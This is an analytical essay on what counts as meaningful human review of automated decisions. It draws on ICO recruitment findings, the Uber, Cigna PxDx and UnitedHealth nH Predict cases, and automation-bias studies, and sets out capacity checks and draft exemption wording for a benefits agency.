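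Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The tools typically analysed written applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a score for "fit". Hiring managers were supposed to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates themselves. The employers took that selection as proof of meaningful human involvement.

Employers' mistake mostly concerned the candidates they rejected. Managers gave priority to candidates with high scores, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

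The ICO illustrates this with a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has access to every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though she made the final click. She had authority, training, access to the evidence and the chance to act in time, but she didn't use them for these candidates.

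A single hiring round can contain both human and solely automated decisions. An employer that checks its process by looking only at the people it hired will find careful human review in every case. That sample omits the candidates rejected on a score alone, who most need the right to contest the result.

The study is better evidence of how the error arises than of how common it is. The ICO writes of "most employers" without giving a figure, and about 30 employers can't represent the whole country. The chapter also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. That is a different practice, because those employers presumably know that nobody reviews the rejections.

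The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose its ten approvers properly examine 1,100 files a week, at 15 minutes each, and click through the other 10,900 at five seconds each. The careful reviews take 275 hours and the clicks about 15, so the director could truthfully say that her staff spend almost all their time on careful review. But under the ICO's approach, the 10,900 decisions they clicked through would be solely automated, nearly eleven times the rule's limit.

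Suppose, though, that the 1,100 files include every refusal and every reduced payment. Then each claimant who stands to lose money gets a proper review, and only people who receive what they asked for are approved with a click. The ICO's guidance would still count the decisions approved with a click, because it treats granting a benefit as a significant decision too. But the 2025 Act's separate rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with adverse effects. A drafter could limit the rule for benefits in the same way, which would give the agency good reason to spend its approvers' time where mistakes hurt claimants most. The rule would have to treat an award of less than the claimant was due as adverse, or the agency could underpay people without triggering a review.

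### What Uber had to prove

The recruitment study shows how an organisation can deceive itself about human approval, while the Uber litigation in Amsterdam concerns what it must show to convince a court. Four drivers lost access to their accounts after Uber concluded that they had committed fraud. Three of them received messages without specific details, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions, and their claim depended partly on whether those decisions were solely automated.

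De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* summarises how Uber explained its account deactivations to the court in 2021. Uber said its software looked for signs of fraud and a specialised team then investigated the circumstances, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

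The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Krakow had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's finding that Uber hadn't shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial warning and temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

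Other details weakened Uber's position. Uber had left its staff's qualifications unclear and had given the drivers no chance to be heard, according to an account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database. Talking to the drivers could have provided evidence that the software lacked. For example, a driver suspected of taking a detour to raise the fare might have been avoiding a closed road, and someone in Krakow looking only at the route on a screen might not know about the closure.

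The Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to prove that the work in Krakow mattered, though it didn't establish that nobody there had read the files. The District Court had accepted a description of the procedure, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of its effect in practice. On the description alone, Uber would meet most of the five conditions, because it had a trained team, an investigation and two people who had to agree, which is more than the benefits agency has.

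Because of this distinction, Uber had to tell drivers which factors were behind the decisions and how much weight each had. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, and the company owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, over different decisions, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator, says the fine was for suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and for suspending or removing them over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this and is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), and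 it says it has never automated a permanent deactivation (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). Since the regulator found no human involvement at all, the case doesn't help much in deciding how much involvement is enough. But a company that relies on its review policy will again have to show that people carried it out.

### What paperwork can and can't show

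An organisation can document all five conditions, but the documents prove more for some than for others.

| Condition | What an organisation can show on paper | What would show it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | a policy that lets approvers refuse | approvers refuse recommendations without needing anyone's permission |
| Competence | training certificates | approvers can explain a decision and where the system tends to fail |
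| Evidence | access rights to the full file | approvers open the file and give reasons that depend on its contents |
| Timing | a process chart | the approval is dated before the first effect on the claimant |
| Influence | a statement that people make the final decision | approvers stop recommendations that are wrong |

Timing is the easiest to verify, because two reliable dates are almost enough to establish it. Access to evidence is harder to verify, because a log can show that an approver opened a file, but she may not have read it. Influence is the hardest to establish from records, and even a record of refusals needs careful interpretation.

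The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. A ticked box saying "I have considered all relevant evidence" adds little to a signature, because an approver can tick it just as quickly. A short reason that mentions a fact from the file is better evidence of involvement, although staff can paste in standard reasons and software can write them.

### Who has to prove it

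Because the evidence will often be incomplete, the burden of proof can decide the case. In Dutch civil cases, the party that relies on certain facts normally has to prove them, which would have been hard for drivers who had never seen the Krakow office. A Leiden professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise, but don't answer, the question of whether the Court of Appeal partly reversed that burden. Either way, Uber lost the point because it hadn't backed up its account of its own staff's work.

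Putting the burden of proof on the organisation makes practical sense because it has the logs, the files and access to the approvers. A claimant usually has only a letter. If she had to prove that nobody had read her file, she would first need evidence from the organisation, and an organisation that kept poor records would be harder to challenge than one that kept good ones.

The drawback is that an honest organisation might lose its exemption only because it failed to document good work. A small charity whose two caseworkers know every claimant may make better decisions but keep worse logs than a large department. Drafters can reduce this problem by allowing several kinds of evidence, including interviews with approvers and a sample of their cases.

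For the benefits agency, the exemption might read:

> A decision counts as human-approved only if a person with the authority and competence to change it has examined the evidence in the case, considered relevant facts the AI system did not use, and reached her own conclusion before the decision takes effect. The agency must prove that these conditions were met. Any decision that does not qualify counts towards the weekly limit.

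The agency with ten approvers would fail, because at least 10,800 of its decisions a week would now count towards the limit. The agency with a hundred approvers could pass, but only narrowly. To stay within the limit, it must properly check 11,000 files a week, which takes 2,750 of its 3,000 hours. If nine approvers were ill for a week, it would exceed the limit. Counting over three months instead of one week would prevent such a short absence from triggering an outside review.

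Record-keeping takes time from the same hours approvers have for reviewing files. If approvers spent two minutes writing a reason for each file, reviewing the 11,000 files would take about 3,117 hours in total. That would trigger the review for the well-staffed agency, even though the records were meant to exempt it. The drafter could have the software automatically log what approvers open, and ask for written reasons only in a random sample of files. Asking for reasons only when an approver disagrees with the system would save time, but it would be a mistake because disagreeing would then take about two minutes longer than agreeing, which would give tired approvers another reason to agree.

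## Checking whether approvers had time and freedom to disagree

Under the proposed exemption, the benefits agency must prove that its approvers examined each file and reached their own conclusions. An auditor can test this by first checking whether the approvers had time to do what the agency says they did, and then whether disagreeing with the system would have had any bad consequences for them. This is quicker than rereading files, which leads to an argument about every case, and it doesn't require the auditor to judge any individual decision.

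### Calculating review capacity

An auditor can calculate review capacity from three figures:

review capacity = approvers × review hours per approver ÷ time for one proper review

The agency's approvers have 300 hours a week for 12,000 files. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can properly review at most 1,500 of those files, or 12.5%, however conscientious they are.

The agency will probably dispute the 12 minutes. The earlier examples assumed 15, which gives a capacity of 1,200 files, and the director might claim that five are enough, which gives 3,600. The auditor can avoid much of this argument by using the formula to calculate the time available per file. To stay within the limit of 1,000 unexamined decisions, the approvers must examine 11,000 files in 300 hours, which leaves 98 seconds for each, and the auditor then only has to decide whether that is enough.

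An auditor can estimate how long a proper review takes by timing experienced caseworkers as they decide a few dozen randomly chosen files without seeing the AI system's recommendation. Reading speed also gives a minimum. If the average file contains 2,500 words and a caseworker reads 250 words a minute, she needs ten minutes just to read it. The auditor shouldn't take the figure from the agency's own approval log, because the log records how long approvers spend now, which will be too short if they rush.

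The auditor should also check the hours. If each approver spends five of their 30 hours on meetings and training, the capacity at 12 minutes a file falls from 1,500 files to 1,250. The auditor should do the calculation separately for each approver, since a department can have enough hours overall while one person signs most of the files.

### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors, called medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had built a system that let its medical directors skip these steps.

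Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses software to compare the test or treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, who can refuse it. Former employees said the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

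Cigna's internal documents showed more than 300,000 claim refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

The auditor can estimate review time without the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna disputes, by dividing a generous guess at working hours by the number of cases. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director had refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 hours a week and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim. One of her colleagues refused more than 80,000 claims in two months, and another refused more than 63,000. The estimate assumes that the scorecard counted refusals, as former Cigna doctors said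 it did. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Nominal review also affected which claims Cigna refused. Alan Muney, whose team created PxDx, said that for cheap claims a conventional review cost more than paying the bill. Former executives put the cost of processing a refusal at a few hundred dollars. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Conventional reviews at $200 each would have cost $3.6 million, leaving Cigna little reason to refuse the claims.

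The requirement for a doctor's review had therefore limited refusals, because doctors' time is expensive. When doctors signed refusals in batches, they met the requirement on paper, but it no longer limited refusals. The same could happen at the benefits agency if it checked payments that had always been too small to justify a caseworker's time.

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* gives a different account. It describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or AI. The company says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims reviewed this way, that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. It also says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again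 denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

Whether PxDx is AI matters for a rule that applies only to AI systems, but it doesn't affect the capacity calculation. Doctors need time to examine the refusals they sign, whether a neural network or a lookup table produced the list.

### The ruling on pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans stated that "a Medical Director" would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the patients argued that PxDx had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors used PxDx, so a medical director had made each decision.

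Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading on 31 March 2025. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, he described it as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard for interpreting the plan.

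The ruling leaves open whether Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. Cigna had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. The judge did dismiss the patients' claim for wrongly denied benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients also couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer declared that PxDx hadn't processed their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary.

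Drafters can learn the most from the plan's wording. The patients could rely on its promise that a medical director would *make* the decision. Cigna's argument would have been much stronger if the plan had promised only that a medical director would sign it, which is all the benefits agency's original rule requires of its approvers.

Both sides set out their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The patients call the doctors' part "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the refusal if they agreed with it. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says documents and testimony will show this.

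No court has yet decided who is right. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed on 24 August 2026, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and one of its last witnesses is due to testify in mid-October. The two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

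### Files that need only a few seconds

Cigna reasonably argues in its defence that some cases are simple. If a plan never covers chemical peels for cosmetic reasons and the bill gives a cosmetic reason, a doctor may need only a few seconds. An average of 90 seconds at the benefits agency could also be enough. Suppose 11,400 of its 12,000 files are routine renewals that take one minute each, and the other 600 are difficult cases that take 11 minutes each. The renewals would take 190 hours and the difficult cases 110, which add up to the 300 hours the approvers have.

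An agency that relies on this argument should say in advance which files are simple and have someone test that claim on a sample. Otherwise it can pass the capacity check by calling a file simple whenever an approver has dealt with it quickly. The auditor should also find out who sorts the files. If the AI system does, it may label a difficult file as a routine renewal, and the approver will have only one minute to find a mistake that takes 11 minutes to discover.

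One of Cigna's refusals shows how a case can look simpler than it is. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A diagnosis of deficiency would have justified the test, but his doctor needed the test to make that diagnosis. A reviewer could see in a second that the diagnosis and test codes didn't match, but would have to read the file to learn why the doctor had ordered the test.

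Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This doctor had read the records, or at least cited them, and still missed the point. An independent reviewer from outside the company overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The capacity check can show that a proper review was impossible, but it can't detect an error like the second doctor's. An approver with 15 minutes for each file may not pay attention, or may read every page and reason badly. Attention may also fade over a long session even if the average time per file stays the same.

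The time an approver needs also depends on what they are supposed to find out. Officers using Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, reportedly approved targets in as little as twenty seconds. The news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported this in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm someone's sex, but it is hard to see how an officer could establish in that time that the target was a militant.

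The Israeli army disputed the account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The twenty-second figure comes from anonymous officers, and no outsider has published logs that could confirm or refute it. If the army's description is right, the time spent on a Lavender entry would be only part of the review, and an auditor would have to count the analysts' other work too. The same applies at a benefits agency where a caseworker investigates a claim before the approver sees it.

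### Pressure to follow the forecast

Approvers with plenty of time may still follow the system if, like the staff of Poland's employment services, they fear punishment for disagreeing.

nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of standard Medicare. The news outlet STAT obtained documents showing that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 within 1%, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Employees who didn't comply risked losing their jobs, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the award entry for STAT's series.

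The 1% target leaves almost no room for judgment. STAT described a forecast of 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder who was insured by another company, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. On a stay of that length, a 3% margin is 12 hours and a 1% margin is four. A case manager who thought a patient needed one more day would far exceed the 1% margin for that patient.

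The target would be less strict if naviHealth applied it to the average stay, as the award entry's phrase "overall target" suggests. With 100 patients forecast to stay 16.6 days each, a case manager could then grant about 16 extra days in total. But if 30 patients each needed one more day, she would have to send some of them home early or shorten other patients' stays.

The pressure apparently reached the company's physician reviewers as well as its case managers. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) says that these reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time in rehabilitation. A second approval adds little if it follows the same forecast as the first.

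UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson also said that it doesn't make coverage decisions but helps patients and nursing homes plan care, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. But if the staff targets were as reported, case managers had a strong reason to treat the algorithm's forecast as a decision.

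### What the reversals show

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion by setting the 1% target. It also claims that more than 90% of refusals based on nH Predict are reversed when patients appeal, although few do.

The 90% figure is alarming, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because the patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases or the most help. Cigna's documents give a rough idea of how few may appeal, since the company expected only 5% of people to challenge a PxDx refusal. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 50 and win 45, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%, depending on how many of the 950 that nobody appealed were also wrong. To narrow that range, someone would have to review a random sample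 of the unappealed refusals.

An auditor can treat a high reversal rate as some evidence of whether staff were free to disagree. If outside reviewers reject 45 of 50 refusals that the company's own staff had all accepted, either the outsiders saw new evidence or the staff lacked the time, skill or freedom to reach the same conclusion. The auditor can check which by looking at what evidence the patients added on appeal.

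A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to give the patients access to older documents. The increase doesn't prove that nH Predict caused wrongful refusals, because UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time, and some of the care it had previously paid for may have been unnecessary.

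As in the Cigna case, the surviving part of the lawsuit depends on the insurer's documents, in which UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. UnitedHealth says the patients' case rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It asked the court to examine first whether the algorithm had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, partly because doing so would have caused delay and duplicated work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

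Anyone auditing whether approvers were free to disagree can use the March 2026 order as a list of documents to request. It requires UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who recommend how long patients should receive care. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the algorithm. The court didn't require the source code, and an auditor also needs it less than the bonus scheme to learn whether employees could disagree with a forecast.

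The case is still far from a verdict. In May the court reset the timetable for experts and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the patients were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### When disagreement takes more work

An organisation can discourage disagreement without setting a target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases for immigration officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it and reported in 2024 that officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The Home Office called the tool rules-based rather than AI, and said a person remained responsible for each decision.

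The Home Office may have a good reason to want explanations, since managers can use them to find faults in the tool. But, as at the benefits agency, asking for reasons only when officials reject the tool's output makes agreeing quicker. The documents explain how the form works but don't show how often it changed an official's mind.

An auditor can measure how much longer it takes to disagree by processing the same test file twice, accepting the recommendation once and rejecting it once. If the benefits agency's approvers need 90 seconds to accept a recommendation and another two minutes to reject it, the extra time for each rejection is enough to accept more than one other file. The auditor should then check whether the agency reduces approvers' quotas to allow for this extra work. If it doesn't, an approver who must clear 1,200 files a week falls behind whenever she disagrees.

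Interviews can reveal undocumented pressure. The auditor might ask each approver privately to describe the last recommendation she rejected and what happened afterwards. If nobody can remember rejecting one, the system may simply be accurate. But the agency will have trouble claiming that approvers decide freely if several of them remember a manager phoning after a rejection.

### Laws that require individual review

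Some US lawmakers have responded to cases like these by specifying more precisely what a doctor must do. Arizona's HB 2175, signed in 2025 and effective July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each refusal an insurer makes on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The wording covers both PxDx and nH Predict, whether or not either counts as AI.

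The word "individually" should rule out signing 50 refusals with one click. But it sets no minimum time for a review, so a medical director could open 50 files in a row, glance at each, and claim to have complied. "Solely" also leaves a loophole, because she can say that she relied on both the recommendation and her own experience.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. An auditor can at least check whether the reviewer opened the medical history and had time to read it.

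Neither law requires insurers to report the figures needed for the capacity check. A drafter could add a clause requiring each insurer to report how many refusals each medical director signed and how many hours the director spent on them. If an insurer reported 121,000 refusals by one doctor in two months, the regulator could investigate those refusals first. The insurer might respond by overstating the hours, but payroll records and login times could expose it.

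Medicare's WISeR pilot shows why a rule requiring clinician review should also address financial incentives. In the pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste. Software can help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Their clinicians may have enough time and full authority to disagree with the software, but each treatment they allow can reduce their employer's income.

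Medicare can adjust what it pays the companies based on the quality of their work, which may offset some of that pressure. An auditor should still check whether a clinician's pay or job security depends on how many requests she turns down. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be a bonus for approvers whose decisions reduce spending. They could freely disagree with a recommendation to pay a claimant, but not with a recommendation to refuse one, and an overall count of their disagreements would not show this difference.

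## Estimating how often approvers accept wrong AI advice

Suppose the benefits agency has its hundred approvers, they have 15 minutes for each file, no bonus depends on what they decide, and no manager phones after a rejection. If 2% of the AI system's 12,000 weekly recommendations are wrong, the approvers see 240 wrong recommendations a week. The catch rate is the share of these that they reject or correct. At a catch rate of 90%, 24 wrong decisions go out each week, compared with 168 at a catch rate of 30%.

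A catch rate means little unless we also know how many correct recommendations the approvers reject. An approver who decided each file by coin toss would catch half of the mistakes but also reject 5,880 correct recommendations a week.

### How careful people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

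At the benefits agency, the system might recommend refusing a claim because of a large savings account. The bank statement in the file shows that the account belongs to the claimant's father, who has the same name. An approver who has the statement and still signs the refusal makes a commission error. In another file, the claimant mentions a disability that entitles her to a supplement. The system overlooks it, and the approver makes an omission error by overlooking it too. Omission errors are harder to count because the log contains no bad advice about the supplement, only a payment that is too small. A drafter should therefore define "wrong recommendation" to include incomplete recommendations.

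Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and argued that both errors can come from the way people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes them as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. This isn't necessarily laziness, because an approver with several things to do has a good reason to spend her effort elsewhere if the system is nearly always right.

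Close attention doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people also anchor on an answer they have seen, adjusting it too little. For example, an approver working alone might set a housing allowance at 700 a month. If the system proposes 500, she may notice that the rent has gone up but raise the figure only to 550, believing she has corrected the error.

A plausible answer can also make people look for less evidence. For example, an approver who is told that a claimant has too much in savings might open the bank statement, see the balance and stop before checking that the claimant's name is on it. People defer to an algorithm even more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

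### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Some of the best recent evidence comes from doctors using large language models. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations shown to a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

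*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% of the three with wrong advice right, which suggests a similar catch rate. The benefits agency shouldn't expect to match that rate, because an approver sees every recommendation, whereas only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician notes.

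The trial also had no group working without AI. Some of the 14 points may reflect help the doctors missed rather than harm from the wrong advice. Separating the two requires knowing how the doctors would have answered alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 of their own mistakes.

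CORA's advice made the doctors considerably more accurate overall, but it lowered their accuracy on the questions CORA got wrong. The published figures imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors answered 48 of these correctly (52%) on their own, but only 31 (34%) after seeing CORA's answer.

Doctors were more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought that CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so some of this difference may have another cause. For example, a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that links to evidence will make approvers more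 critical. A link to the bank statement could make the mistaken refusal look better founded, because the statement does show a high balance.

Chanda and colleagues don't think the doctors in their study deferred blindly to the AI. The doctors accepted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. People who simply obeyed would have accepted nearly all the right advice and resisted almost none of the wrong advice.

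### When the machine is silent, and when the reader is experienced

These studies gave doctors wrong advice but didn't test what people miss when a system fails to raise an alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to track a target and watch several gauges, and some had an automated aid that announced important events and recommended actions.

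Students using the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were always reliable. The students were novices in a laboratory, so the exact percentages don't carry over to a benefits agency. The experiment is useful mainly because the group without the aid shows that the events were easy to notice for anyone who had to look for them.

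One would expect professionals to do better, and they do, but less than one might hope. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. To build trust, they made the first ten correct, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

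| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference. An agency that assessed its approvers on ordinary files might conclude that its juniors were as good as its veterans, and learn otherwise only when the system made a mistake. But even the veterans accepted the suggestion or made another error in more than half of the cases where it was wrong.

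Like the trial in Pakistan, the study is limited because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with none. Some of the mammograms may also have been hard to rate without any suggestion. Making 12 mistakes in 40 cases would be a very poor record for a real product. It's unclear which way this skews the result, since frequent mistakes might make readers suspicious, while rare ones may be harder to notice.

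### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, a discriminatory recommendation may predict well on average and still treat people unfairly. Lawmakers often expect human oversight to correct this too. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

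Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. There were three groups:

- 460 professionals chose without AI;
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality;
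- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They chose Italians less often with the generic AI. The evidence on gender is less clear. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them, but the detailed results in the full report say it reduced the preference for women.

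Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI much. Even when an AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

A high number of rejections is poor evidence that anyone is correcting the system, because reviewers can reject good and bad advice alike. The professionals rejected nearly half of the strongest recommendations without singling out the discriminatory ones. They also rejected good advice. Bankers who chose alone got back 109 points on average from a loan of 100, and those with the generic AI got 110. They would have got 120 by always following its advice.

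The design probably made good corrections difficult. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only facts that the professionals could also see, and professionals without AI did no better than chance at predicting who would add up numbers quickly. A real loan officer may have extra information from meeting the applicant, but she also has an employer, and professionals whom the researchers interviewed afterwards generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

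People followed biased advice more readily in a University of Washington experiment, in which 528 Americans screened candidates for 16 types of job. They mirrored a simulated AI's racial preferences even when these were moderate, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Human involvement did not reliably remove the AI's bias in either experiment.

### People who noticed the errors

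Unlike laboratory participants, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, knew that their mistakes could do serious harm. They answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which reports to investigate, with the help of a tool that scored each child's risk. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to show an incorrectly calculated score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a fault that made a tool display some wrong scores to check whether staff noticed. The staff responded to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

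This is probably the best evidence against a general rule that people defer to machines, since it comes from real cases. It's still a comparison of cases that a fault happened to affect, not a randomised trial. It also covers only one kind of wrong score. The staff noticed scores that didn't match what the tool should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed that.

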